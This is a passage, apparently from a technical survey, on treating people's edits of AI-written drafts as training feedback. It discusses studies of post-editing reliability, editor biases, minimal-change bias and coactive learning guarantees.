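The employee could give the reason for the edit by clicking a tag such as "private" or writing a short note. Tags are quick and easy to count, but they cover only the reasons the developer thought of. A note can give any reason, but it takes longer to write and a model has to interpret it.

Stated reasons can help with comparisons too. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) collected people's choices, the features they preferred and their descriptions of what mattered. It treated any feature a person didn't mention in their description as unimportant to them. A model of people's preferences learned better from this combination than from choices alone. In the Okafor example, a note about medical privacy would count as evidence that length didn't matter to the employee. That inference fails if the employee mentions only the first reason that comes to mind.

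Wikipedia asks editors to summarise their changes. *Edisum* (2024) examined the summaries of 100 edits to English Wikipedia. About 80% described what the editor had changed, which a computer can work out by comparing the two versions. Only 30–40% explained why. About 35% were misleading, mostly because they were too vague or covered only part of the edit. A developer who took these summaries at face value would attach the wrong reason to many changes. Asking people specifically why they made a change might get better answers than a blank summary box.

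People also give sincere reasons that can't be the real ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the swapped answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Some explanations still referred to the original choice, so people hadn't always forgotten their reasons. Wu tested only choices, and it would probably be harder to fool people about an edit they had just written.

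Even experts' considered explanations may not help a model imitate them. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals. The researchers adapted a model to predict each expert's scores by making small, targeted changes to its internal weights. They first gave the model only the expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made predictions less accurate for seven experts, in one case by 13 percentage points. It made no difference for one expert and improved accuracy for another.

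The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, and Lin and colleagues suggest that some may have been rationalising. The technique may also have been a poor way to teach a model written rules, so the result is weak evidence that the criteria were false. Asking people for their reason at the moment of the edit would at least give them less time to invent one.

A developer can check the employee's stated reason against the next edit. If the employee tags the deletion as "private" but leaves "because Jo has flu" in the next email, privacy may not have been the whole reason, or Jo may have said it was fine to tell people.

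## Whether the edited version is really preferred

A developer who can't tell why someone edited a draft can still treat the edit as a comparison in which the edited text beats the draft. This assumes only that the edited text is better. People sometimes make a text worse when they edit for pay, in a hurry or on behalf of others, though hardly anyone intends to.

### Preference by construction

Berger and colleagues consider a post-edit a preference "by construction" because the editor writes it to improve on the draft. An annotator may struggle to choose between two plausible translations if one is more fluent and the other more faithful. The post-editor avoids this difficulty by writing the second text to be better in whatever way matters to them.

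*Can AI writing be salvaged?* makes a similar case for creative writing. Two answers from a model can differ in many ways and still be equally bad, so a choice between them may teach the model little about good writing. An edited paragraph differs from its draft only where the writer wanted a change.

The argument holds only if the editor changed the draft because something was wrong with it, the result is better as a whole, and the editor's idea of "better" matches that of the person whose wishes the developer wants to learn. Someone who edits their own email before sending it meets these conditions fairly well, because they could have sent the draft as it was and will bear the consequences if the new version is worse. A paid editor may meet none of them.

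### Editing because it is the job

People asked to edit tend to find something to change. Kreutzer and colleagues' annotators left a quarter of sentences alone when marking errors but almost none when correcting them. The creative writers in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* made an average of 10.2 changes to paragraphs they had rated 2 out of 10, and still made 2.4 to paragraphs they had rated 10. The writers also disagreed about how much editing a text needs. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 changes per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3.

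Editors may also treat a text differently depending on where it came from. In *Beyond Human-Only* (2024), Liu, Riley and colleagues had linguists edit German translations of 460 English passages. The linguists changed 68% of a leading machine system's translations but only 35% of those by professional translators, although expert raters found the machine's translations slightly better. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook human translators' errors because the patterns are familiar. Editors who could tell which translations came from a machine might also have expected those to need more work.

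Some unnecessary edits make a text neither better nor worse, such as replacing "begin" with "start". If a developer records the edited version as preferred, they will train the model to treat one editor's word choice as an improvement.

### Repairs that add new faults

Someone who cuts a long apology from an email may accidentally cut the offer of a refund along with it. To find out how often editing helps overall, Liu and colleagues had experts mark the errors in translations before and after human editing. Each error added points to the translation's score, so lower scores are better:

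| Draft | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, leading system | 3.30 | 2.98 |
| English to German, average system | 6.45 | 3.83 |
| English to German, human translator | 3.79 | 3.53 |
| Chinese to English, leading system | 2.22 | 1.87 |
| Chinese to English, average system | 3.98 | 2.23 |
| Chinese to English, human translator | 2.05 | 1.91 |

Editing improved the average in every row, by far the most where the machine's draft was mediocre. The share of the leading system's German translations with no errors rose from 33.5% to 45.7%. But some passages got worse. A second round of editing raised the German human translations' score from 3.53 to 3.70, a difference too small to mean much. When a language model edited the leading system's German drafts, their score rose slightly, from 3.30 to 3.36.

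A developer who wants to use edits as comparisons needs to know how many of them were improvements, and these averages don't show that. The leading German system's score fell by 0.32 points, which would happen if 32% of passages improved by one point and the rest stayed the same, or if 60% improved by one point and 28% got worse by one point. In the second case, nearly a third of the changed passages would give the developer a pair with the wrong winner.

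Dialogues written by a language model show the same pattern of larger gains from heavier editing. In *Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (2024), people rated 208 of them before and after human editing. The average score for ease of understanding rose only from 4.05 to 4.18, while the score for how likely they were to be machine-written fell from 3.30 to 2.88. The machine-written score fell by 0.60 for heavily edited dialogues and 0.25 for lightly edited ones.

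The result also depends on the editor. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), human evaluators scored post-edits by language technology experts higher than those by translators. Translators tended to produce poorer post-edits when they worked from poorer drafts, whereas the experts did well even with the weakest system's drafts.

These studies suggest that it is safest to assume people prefer the edited version when the draft is bad. As models improve, editors will more often work on drafts like the leading system's, which have less room for improvement, and a careless change is more likely to outweigh the repairs.

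### Editors who ignored the feedback

HelpSteer3, the collection of edits by Wang and colleagues, shows what can happen when paid editors disagree with their instructions. The researchers wanted to train one model to criticise answers and another to revise them. They took requests from logs of ChatGPT conversations and had various other models write two answers to each. Annotators then wrote two to ten sentences of feedback on each answer, starting with a verdict between "not helpful" and "perfectly helpful". The project recruited more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries, who could check facts online but weren't allowed to use language models.

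Annotators whose verdicts differed most from the others' tended to be mistaken, so the researchers kept only the three pieces of feedback that agreed most closely. They sent these to the editors, who also had to summarize their changes. The researchers then used a language model to check which feedback each summary addressed, and dropped any it didn't address. The resulting training set had 14,461 edited answers, with an average of 2.3 pieces of feedback each. About a third of the answers were to general requests, another third to requests involving languages other than English, and most of the rest to programming requests.

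Some of the editors who ignored the feedback had their tasks redone, so for 3,274 answers the researchers could compare a "bad" edit that ignored the feedback with a "good" edit that followed it. The bad edits removed an average of 122 characters, about 7% of the answer.

When the researchers examined a sample of cases where editors disagreed with the feedback, they found that the people who wrote the feedback were right much more often than the editors. They suspect that this was because of incentives. An editor who acknowledges a serious fault has to fix it, whereas someone writing feedback can point it out without having to do more work.

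A developer couldn't find the bad edits just by looking for shorter answers, because the changes in length varied enormously within both groups. Whether good editing shortens or lengthens a text also depends on the task. In the main training data, edits made programming answers 782 characters longer on average, probably because editors added explanations and handled cases the draft had missed. Edits made multilingual answers 91 characters shorter.

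The bad edits weren't necessarily worse than the drafts. Wang and colleagues used their data to train a reward model to score a good edit above both a bad edit and an unchanged draft, but they didn't rank the bad edit against the draft. An editor who ignored the feedback and cut a rambling paragraph may still have improved the answer. HelpSteer3 does show that editors' choices can reflect the effort a change requires as well as how much they think it would help.

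### When the editor isn't the reader

The people who typed the original requests into ChatGPT never saw the HelpSteer3 edits. The editors and feedback writers had to guess what those users wanted, as annotators do when they compare answers.

Even an expert who edits a text for a particular reader may prefer a different version than the reader does. Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians nearly always needed to edit these drafts, which were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the model wrote a 103-word draft about a patient's knee and elbow pain, and the physician sent a 59-word reply.

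Patients might have preferred the longer version. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people, who were 0.30 points more satisfied on a five-point scale with replies written by AI than with those written by humans. When told who had written the reply, however, they were less satisfied if it was an AI. The survey compared AI replies with human ones, so it doesn't show whether patients would prefer an AI draft to a doctor's edited version of it.

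A doctor may also have good reasons to send something the patient likes less. For example, the draft may recommend an X-ray that the patient can't be expected to recognize as unnecessary. The edit is still good evidence of what the doctor wanted to send. The developer has to decide whether the model should satisfy doctors or patients to know if the edit is the right evidence for training.

### How reliable comparisons are

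Edits can be imperfect and still be more reliable than comparisons. Much of the case against comparisons in translation rests on *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 paper by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler. In their experiment, fourteen university students saw 400 pairs of English translations of sentences from German TED talks, and chose the better translation in each pair or said they had no preference. Another 16 rated the same 800 translations individually on a five-point scale. Each group saw some items twice, so the researchers could check whether people agreed with themselves as well as with one another.

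The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Measure | Comparisons | Five-point ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people, all judgments | 0.239 | 0.231 |
| After adjusting for harsh and generous raters | Not applicable | 0.282 |
| After also removing inconsistent people | 0.391 | 0.506 |
| After removing disputed translations instead | 0.352 | 0.324 |
| Agreement with oneself | 0.509 | 0.401 |

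Before any adjustments, ratings and comparisons were almost equally reliable. Ratings were much more reliable only when the researchers adjusted them for each person's habits and then removed everyone who was too inconsistent, which left eight of the 16 people who gave ratings and five of the 14 who made comparisons. When the researchers removed the translations that people disagreed about most, comparisons were slightly more reliable. People also agreed with themselves more often when comparing, but with so few participants this could have been chance.

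Later papers describe a clearer result than the original paper, which calls the reliability of ratings and comparisons "comparable". *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, which shares two authors with the original, reports only the scores that exclude inconsistent participants and concludes that comparisons are not easier to judge. Berger and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that comparisons are less reliable than ratings, and use this to motivate training on post-edits. The original paper does provide some support for ratings, because a reward model trained on the adjusted ratings predicted translation quality better than one trained on comparisons. But nobody in the experiment edited anything, so it can't show that edits are more reliable than comparisons.

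Agreement can be low outside translation too. In *ATune* (2026), a study of automatic photo retouching, 157 people compared pairs of edited photographs. Excluding ties, one person's choice matched the majority of the others only 67.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, which adding annotators wouldn't remove.

The contractors who compared answers for Ouyang and colleagues picked the better one about 84% of the time, according to the earlier estimate based on how often they agreed. If that is typical, more than 84% of edits must be real improvements for pairs made from edits to be more reliable than single comparisons.

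### Biases in what people choose

The kind of mistake judges make matters as well as the number. Collecting more judgments tends to cancel out the errors of judges who sometimes choose at random, but if judges consistently favour the wrong quality, it will only make the model more confident in the same mistake.

Answer length is often suspected as a source of bias. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* attributes the redundant explanations and florid descriptions in models' writing to annotators' preference for wordy answers. The editors who ignored feedback in HelpSteer3 tended to shorten answers instead. Training on comparisons might therefore make a model wordy, while training on careless edits might make it omit things that people need.

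The evidence about confident writing is better. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 adults in Britain to write paragraphs giving their political opinions. A language model then wrote a version of each paragraph, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion. They preferred the AI version 63% of the time and their own 16% of the time.

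More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made their writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Most of the writers had said they didn't want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme, yet they often chose the paragraphs that did. Warning a new group of writers about such effects didn't significantly change how often they chose the AI version.

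The writers may have chosen the AI versions because they also seemed clearer and much more informative, and accepted them despite what they objected to. But when Röttger and colleagues used reward models to choose AI paragraphs that distorted people's opinions less, writers became less willing to accept the paragraphs. This suggests that at least some of what made the paragraphs attractive was linked to what the writers had objected to.

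Even when asked to edit, the writers changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their changes were small. An unedited paragraph in this study was therefore weak evidence that the writer would have approved of everything in it, including how it made them look to others.

Flattery may affect comparisons and edits differently. Someone comparing two answers might prefer the one that praises their question. Few people would add such praise when editing an answer, but they might well leave it in if it was already there.

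### A blind test of the draft against the edit

A developer can test whether edits are improvements by showing people each draft beside its edited version, in random order and without saying which is which. The judges shouldn't have written or edited either text. If they choose the edited version about half the time, the edits don't improve the drafts on average.

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* tested this preference with 200 paragraphs. Three professional writers ranked each draft against a human-edited version and a version edited by a language model. They didn't know how the versions differed, and none judged a paragraph they had seen before. They put the human-edited version first 65% of the time and the draft last 60% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1.

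The human-edited version beat the draft in about 76% to 85% of the rankings. The paper doesn't report this range, but it can be worked out from the figures given. The human-edited version had an average rank of 1.50 and came first 65% of the time, so it must have come last about 15% of the time. The draft had an average rank of 2.51 and came last 60% of the time, so it must have come first about 9% of the time. The draft beat the human-edited version only when the draft came first or the human-edited version came last. These cases make up about 24% of the rankings if they never happened together, and 15% if they overlapped as much as possible.

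Some of the votes for the draft were probably mistakes by the judges. If a judge picks the better text with probability $p$, and a share $q$ of the edits are improvements while the rest make the text worse, then the share of votes for the edited version is

$$v = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{v-(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

If these judges were right 84% of the time, like Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, a vote share of 76% would mean that 88% of the edits were improvements, and a share of 84% or more would mean that all of them were. If the judges were right 90% of the time, between 83% and 94% of the edits would be improvements. Pairs made from these edits were probably about as reliable as single comparisons, and perhaps more reliable.

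These conditions favoured the edited versions. Professional writers had made about eight changes to each paragraph, and the judges came from the same group, so editors and judges may have shared ideas about good prose that ordinary readers don't have. The result may not hold when someone lightly corrects a good answer about tax.

Wang and colleagues also ran a blind test, but on revisions by their trained models. Annotators compared a model's ordinary answers to 44 questions with answers from the full system, which criticised and revised several drafts and then chose the best. They judged the system's answer better for 16 questions, worse for seven and about the same for 21. The test doesn't isolate the effect of editing, because the system could also choose among several answers. It also doesn't show whether the human edits in HelpSteer3 were improvements.

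A developer could run a similar test on 200 pairs of paragraphs for about 137 dollars. At the earlier estimate of 123 seconds per pair, judging would take about seven hours, paid at 20 dollars an hour. Making the 200 edits would have cost 480 dollars. With one vote on each pair, the developer could estimate the share of votes for the edited version to within about six percentage points. Adding a second judge would double the cost but show how often judges agree, which the developer needs to know to estimate $p$.

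Who should judge the edit depends on what the developer wants to learn. For messages to patients, patients should say which version they find more helpful, and clinicians should check that it is safe. For a personal writing assistant, a stranger's preference could be misleading. A customer might prefer the email that explains Ms Okafor's medical treatment, but that wouldn't make the employee wrong to delete the explanation. The developer could instead show the employee both versions again a few weeks later, without labels, and ask which one they would send.

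## Why edited text stays close to the draft

Edited text tends to stay close to the draft even where the editor would prefer something else. This is called minimal-change bias here. Because of it, an edit may improve a draft but still leave it far from what the editor would most like. It can also mislead a developer into thinking the editor approved of the words left unchanged.

Suppose a writing assistant drafts an email with a wrong date, a long apology and its main request buried in the last paragraph. An employee fixes the date, cuts the apology and sends the email with the request still at the bottom. The employee could have left the request there for several reasons, and the edited email would be identical in each case. They may have decided that moving it wasn't worth the time because they would have had to rewrite the paragraphs around it. They may not have thought of another order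 because they started from the draft, an effect psychologists call anchoring. They may have missed the problem because every sentence read smoothly. Or a manager may have told them to correct mistakes and leave everything else alone.

### Changes that aren't worth the effort

Effort is the easiest of these causes to put into a formula. Let $d$ be the draft, $r(e)$ the reward of an edited text $e$, and $D(d,e)$ the edit distance between them. An editor who weighs the result against the work chooses

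$$e^* = \arg\max_{e}\;\big[\,r(e) - \lambda\, D(d,e)\,\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the reward that each unit of editing has to earn. Bajcsy and colleagues used a similar penalty for people pushing a robot arm. If the possible changes don't affect one another, the editor makes each change whose gain exceeds its cost. For the employee, the numbers might be:

| Change | Gain | Cost | Net | Made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
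| Fix the date | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Cut the apology | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Move the request to the top | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | No |

The employee cares more about where the request appears than about the apology, but changes only the apology. A developer who ignores effort will conclude that moving the request was worth nothing to the employee and that the structure was fine. If the developer knows how much effort each edit takes, they can conclude only that moving the request was worth less than 2.

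The effort of an edit here depends on how many actions it takes, not how many words it changes. Ordinary edit distance counts removing a 40-word apology as 40 deletions, but the employee only has to select it and press a key. Fixing the date takes three actions, cutting the apology two, and restructuring the email twenty. At 0.1 per action, the effort is 0.3 for the date, 0.2 for the apology, and 2 for the restructuring.

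$\lambda$ also changes with circumstances. Suppose the employee is in a hurry and each action has to improve the email by at least 0.6. Fixing the date then has to improve it by 1.8, which it still does, but cutting the apology has to improve it by 1.2, which it doesn't. A developer who compared the two emails might wrongly conclude that the employee had come to like apologies.

A comparison avoids most of this problem because choosing the restructured email takes no more effort than choosing the other one. The developer could show the employee the edited email beside a version with the request at the top. If the restructured version's reward is 1.5 higher, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the employee will pick it 82% of the time. Having a language model write that version costs almost nothing, and the employee only has to read two emails and pick one. As with the apology, though, the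 developer must first suspect that the structure matters.

An experiment with word limits shows that people respond to the effort a change requires. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, asked people to edit the summary of a newspaper article. In one version, participants had to make the summary about 12 words longer or shorter, and 57% made it longer. In the other, they had to cut at least six words or add at least 18, and only 39% made it longer. In a larger experiment, the share who made it longer fell from 63% to 50%. Many people still chose to add, even though the minimum addition was three times the minimum cut.

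### Instructions to change as little as possible

Translation companies commonly distinguish two levels of post-editing. In light post-editing, the editor makes the text accurate and understandable but leaves clumsy phrasing alone. In full post-editing, the editor aims for the quality of a human translation, including appropriate style and terminology. *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026) describes the same two targets and says the choice depends on the purpose and type of text.

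Translators producing one collection of light post-edits were told to do "only the minimal postediting necessary to achieve an acceptable translation quality" (quoted in Toral 2019, *Post-editese*). Even for full post-editing, editors are often instructed to keep as much of the machine's wording as they can.

If an editor told to edit lightly leaves a sentence alone, this shows at most that they found it acceptable. If they were told to edit fully, leaving it alone is better evidence that they liked it. A developer who collects edits without recording the instructions can't tell which applies. Even recorded instructions aren't conclusive, because editors don't always follow them. Artemova and colleagues found that their editors changed far more than recommended.

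### Faults that editors miss

Editors can correct only the faults they notice, and they can miss a wrong meaning in a fluent sentence. Kreutzer and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, in which a mistake passes from one player to the next. In one example, a speaker says, "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today," meaning the ocean as it is now. The machine's German translation wrongly applied "today" to when the speaker is looking. The post-editor changed "today" to "daily" and reworded two other parts of the sentence, but still applied the word to the looking. In another sentence, the machine changed the software name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the edited version kept the wrong name. Kreutzer and colleagues observed that post-editors tended to leave such mistakes in when the rest of the sentence had more obvious ones.

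Professionals also miss many errors. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, translators left 131 of the machine's 358 errors (37%) unchanged, and language technology experts left 68 of 353 (19%).

What editors notice also depends on who they think wrote the text. Chen, Ren and Guo (2026), in *Authority cues and metacognitive miscalibration in linguistic judgment*, tested this with 180 students at Chinese universities who had all taken at least one course in English–Chinese translation. Each student read 12 short translations and decided whether to revise six marked passages in each. Three experts had agreed beforehand that half of the passages contained an error and half were acceptable. The researchers falsely told the students that a senior professional had produced four of the translations and an undergraduate another four. They gave no information about the rest. The labels rotated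 between groups, so each translation appeared equally often under each label.

When the students believed that a professional had written a translation, their odds of missing an error were 1.62 times as high as when they had no information. For example, a student who would otherwise miss 30% of errors would miss 41%. The undergraduate label cut the odds of missing an error by about a quarter.

Chen and colleagues point out that trusting a professional is reasonable, since professionals make fewer mistakes. Trusting a language model with a good record is reasonable too. But if people check a trusted model's drafts less carefully, a developer should treat their unedited sentences as weaker evidence of approval. The experiment named only humans as the source, so it doesn't show how strongly trust in a model would affect editing. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people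 trusted a translation less and edited it more heavily when they believed AI had produced it.

### Post-edits and translations from scratch

Translation can show how much a draft influences the final text, because people can translate the same source with or without a draft. Toral compared post-edited drafts with translations from scratch in three collections of news and subtitles.

One measure was the variety of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, or 0.8. Another was how closely the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech followed the patterns of the target language instead of the source language. A lower score on this measure of grammar means that more of the source language shows through. The table gives the difference from translations written from scratch, as a percentage:

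| Translation | Variety, post-edits | Variety, machine | Grammar, post-edits | Grammar, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, news | −2.1 | −2.9 | −13.8 | −33.7 |
| English to German, news | −1.8 | −3.6 | −11.3 | −32.3 |
| Spanish to German, news | −1.3 | −5.9 | −8.6 | −20.7 |
| English to German, subtitles | −3.9 | −10.9 | −6.3 | −18.7 |
| English to French, subtitles | −1.2 | −6.0 | −2.0 | −11.1 |
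| Chinese to English, news | −4.8 | −7.0 | −3.3 | −3.1 |

The post-edits scored lower than the translations from scratch on both measures in every row. In the first five rows, they also scored between the machine's output and the translations from scratch, as one would expect if editors removed some of the machine's habits and kept others. On vocabulary, the post-edits in those rows closed 30% to 81% of the gap between the machine's output and the translations from scratch. This calculation doesn't work for the last row because its machine scores come from a better system than the one whose drafts people edited.

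The post-edits of news also stayed closer to the length of the source text than translations from scratch, although this didn't clearly hold for subtitles. Toral calls the resulting style "post-editese". It seems hard to spot, since in an earlier study neither translation students nor a classifier with 55 features could tell post-edits from other translations.

Some of these differences may not come from the drafts. In the first three rows, the people translating from scratch worked from the original Czech articles, whereas the post-editors worked from a German, English or Spanish version. Volunteers who didn't have to be professionals produced the subtitles translated from scratch. The Chinese news is the best test because professionals produced both kinds of translation from the original text. It was also the only collection with full post-editing, so instructions for light post-editing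 can't explain its lower variety. But it is only one collection, and its machine drafts came from a 2018 version of Google Translate.

A smaller vocabulary isn't necessarily a fault, and in a technical manual consistency may be better. Readers don't consistently prefer translations from scratch either. In one study that Toral reviews, 63% of participants preferred the translation from scratch of a software manual. Participants rated the post-edits higher for accuracy, the translations from scratch higher for style, and the two the same for clarity. In another study, Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada chose between versions of texts about a library. Of these readers, 49% preferred a post-edit, 42% a translation from scratch and 9% the raw machine output.

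All this is good evidence that post-edits retain features of their drafts, but weaker evidence of minimal-change bias, which also requires that the editors would have preferred something else. They may have been happy with the machine's words once they had seen them.

The draft's influence becomes a practical problem when a company replaces its translation system. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) uses corrections that Amazon's translators made to the output of older systems. The paper describes these post-edits as still tied to the older systems' vocabulary and syntax. It considers them worse in most respects than a newer language model's unaided translations, but better in a few, such as following the company's style guide. A developer who trains the new model to imitate the post-edits may therefore teach it some of the older systems' phrasing.

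### Changing too much

Editors also change text that was already acceptable, sometimes in the same sentence as a necessary correction. In an example from Kreutzer and colleagues, a machine translated "thick" in "It was a thick forest" with the German word for a thick book or a fat person. The post-editor substituted the right word for a dense forest, but also replaced the translation of "It was" with a longer German phrase that means the same thing. Changes like this help explain why the study's annotators changed almost every sentence when correcting.

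Distrust makes people more likely to revise text that is already acceptable. When Chen and colleagues told students that an undergraduate had written a translation, the odds that they would revise an acceptable passage were 1.75 times as high as when they had no information about the translator. Telling them that a professional had written it reduced those odds by about a third. A label that increases trust can therefore reduce needless changes but make people miss more errors, and a label that reduces trust can do the opposite.

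Groups of editors can also differ in whether they more often change correct text or leave errors alone. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, the language technology experts changed correct text 132 times, nearly twice as often as they left an error alone. They replaced it with something equally correct in 99 of those cases and introduced an error in the other 33. The translators changed correct text 75 times and left 131 errors alone.

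People seem most likely to over-edit when editing is their job, when they distrust the source, and when the changes are small and easy. They are more likely to leave a fault in place when they trust the source, when the fault concerns meaning or structure, or when fixing it would take a lot of work. Both can happen in one edit. An editor paid to improve the email may change "begin" to "start" and leave the request at the bottom. A developer who measures dissatisfaction by counting changes will overestimate how much the editor disliked the wording and miss the problem with the structure.

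### Adding and removing

People miss some good edits because those edits involve removing something. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on how people improve objects, ideas and situations. Participants were less likely to find a helpful removal if nothing prompted them to consider one, if they had only one chance to see the drawbacks of adding, or if they had to keep something else in mind. An entry of the same title in FORRT's catalogue of replications records a successful 2022 replication in which participants came up with 1,155 ideas for additions and only 297 for removals.

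The preference for adding is weaker when people edit text. In the two studies by Uhler and colleagues, which also included a grid-symmetry puzzle, people editing text chose to add 57% and 54% of the time. The instructions affected the result in the second study, where 48% of people asked to "change" a summary made it longer, compared with 63% of those asked to "improve" it. A similar difference in the first study was too small to be reliable. These figures exclude responses that left the length unchanged.

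The older language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o were much more likely to add, doing so 71% and 96% of the time on the same tasks. This is a reason for caution about experiments in which GPT-4 plays the user, such as those of Gao and colleagues, because the simulated user might expand a draft that a person would have cut.

*Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary on the experiments by Adams and colleagues, suggests that removing should sometimes be easier than adding because it doesn't require imagining anything new. For example, cutting an apology is easier than writing a better one. In HelpSteer3, editors who ignored the feedback mostly shortened answers, while those who followed it tended to lengthen them, which fits this pattern. People therefore seem more likely to add when they are trying to improve a text and have the time, and to remove when they want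 to finish quickly or when something reminds them that they can.

The employee may have cut the apology because it was easy to cut, and kept three unnecessary paragraphs because deleting them never came to mind. A developer could test this by offering the employee a shorter version alongside the edited one.

### When small edits are enough

A model may be able to learn from edits that leave much of a draft unimproved. This is the central claim of coactive learning, a theory by Shivaswamy and Joachims. In the theory, $\alpha$ is the share of the gap between the draft and the best result that each edit closes.

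In the email example, fixing everything would add 4.5 to the reward, and the employee's two changes add 3, so $\alpha$ is 2/3. If an edit closes less than the fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, let $\xi_t$ be the amount by which it falls short in round $t$. After $T$ rounds, the average shortfall from the best possible result is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}.$$

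Here $w_*$ is the vector of weights that describes what the user really values, $\lVert w_*\rVert$ is its length, and $R$ is the largest possible length of a text's feature vector.

The proof relies on the algorithm's update, which adds the edited text's features to the weights and subtracts the draft's.

1. The system always presents the text that scores highest on its current weights, so the edited text can't score higher. The update therefore never points in the direction of the current weights, and the squared length of the weights grows by at most $4R^2$ per round. After $T$ rounds, their length is at most $2R\sqrt{T}$.
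2. Multiplying the learned weights by the true weights $w_*$, feature by feature, and adding up the results gives the total improvement from all the edits.
3. That sum can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the total improvement is at most $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$.
4. If every edit closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, the total gap is at most $1/\alpha$ times the total improvement. Dividing by $T$ gives the second term of the bound, and edits that close less account for the first.

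With $R = 1$, $\lVert w_*\rVert = 3$ and $\alpha = 2/3$, the second term is $9/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.9 after 100 emails and 0.09 after 10,000. The system can achieve this without being given $\alpha$.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a rate better than $1/\sqrt{T}$, even if every edit produces the best possible text. Weak edits therefore make the guarantee worse by a constant factor but don't change how quickly it improves as $T$ grows. In a simulation with search rankings, feedback that had to close only a tenth of the gap led to larger losses than perfect feedback, but much less than ten times larger, partly because the simulated user often closed more of the gap than required.

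Minimal-change bias can break the condition behind this guarantee. Suppose the assistant learns to get dates right and leave out apologies, but still puts the request at the bottom. The gap is now 1.5, and closing it would take 2 in effort, so the employee sends every draft unchanged. To meet the condition with $\alpha = 2/3$, each edit would have to add 1, but it adds nothing, so $\xi_t = 1$ every time. The first term of the bound is then $1/(2/3) = 1.5$, which is the value of the change the employee never makes, and it stays at 1.5 however many emails they send.

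Features that the draft and the edited text share cancel out in the update, so leaving the structure alone doesn't change the algorithm's weight on structure or count as evidence that the employee likes it. The algorithm can still learn about structure from edits that take little effort, such as moving the request to the top of a three-line email. It will apply what it learned to longer emails too, because it keeps a single weight for each feature. This works only if one of the features describes where the request is and the employee wants the same order in short and long emails.

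*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to models that don't use a simple weighted sum. Its method, CoRLL, treats each edited text as preferred to its draft, trains the model with DPO and collects new edits on the updated model's drafts. The guarantee has the same form, except that the second term depends on how well the training method learns to rank the pairs, and no simple formula describes this for a large language model.

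The experiments used simulated users because collecting edits from people throughout training would have been too expensive. A second model, trained to be good at the task, stood in for the user. It either wrote several new answers and returned the one that was better than the draft by the smallest margin, or rewrote only the last few tokens of the draft. On summaries of Reddit posts, rewriting the last five tokens was enough for the model being trained to keep improving.

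Tucker and colleagues also compared the first kind of feedback with choices between two of the model's own answers. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the original:

| Feedback | Summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better answers | 67% | 59% |
| Slightly better answers, some of them actually worse | 67% | 59% |
| Choices between two answers | 56% | 54% |

In the second row, the simulated user returned its best attempt even when it couldn't improve on the draft. This happened more often as the model got better, until more than 35% of the summary pairs and 45% of the helpful-answer pairs had the wrong winner, but the model still learned about as much. In smaller experiments on film reviews, even the weakest feedback ($\alpha = 0.1$) did about as well as comparisons.

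These results support the idea that an edit can be useful without being very good. They are weaker evidence about edits that stay close to the draft, because the answers in the table were new texts that were only slightly better. Such an answer could put the request at the top of the email even if it improved little else. The simulated user who rewrote the last few tokens did stay close to the draft, but GPT-4 didn't judge that kind of feedback. Tucker and colleagues expect real edits to be more informative than these, since people would correct the worst part of a text and not just its ending. That is plausible for faults that are easy to see and fix. But neither simulated user had to weigh whether a change was worth the work, so the experiments didn't test what happens when people leave the same hard-to-fix fault in every draft.

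## Three ways to train on an edit

When someone edits a draft, the developer has the request, the draft and the edited text. Misra and colleagues describe three ways to train a model on them. The model can learn to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the draft, or to write drafts that need less editing.

### What each method uses

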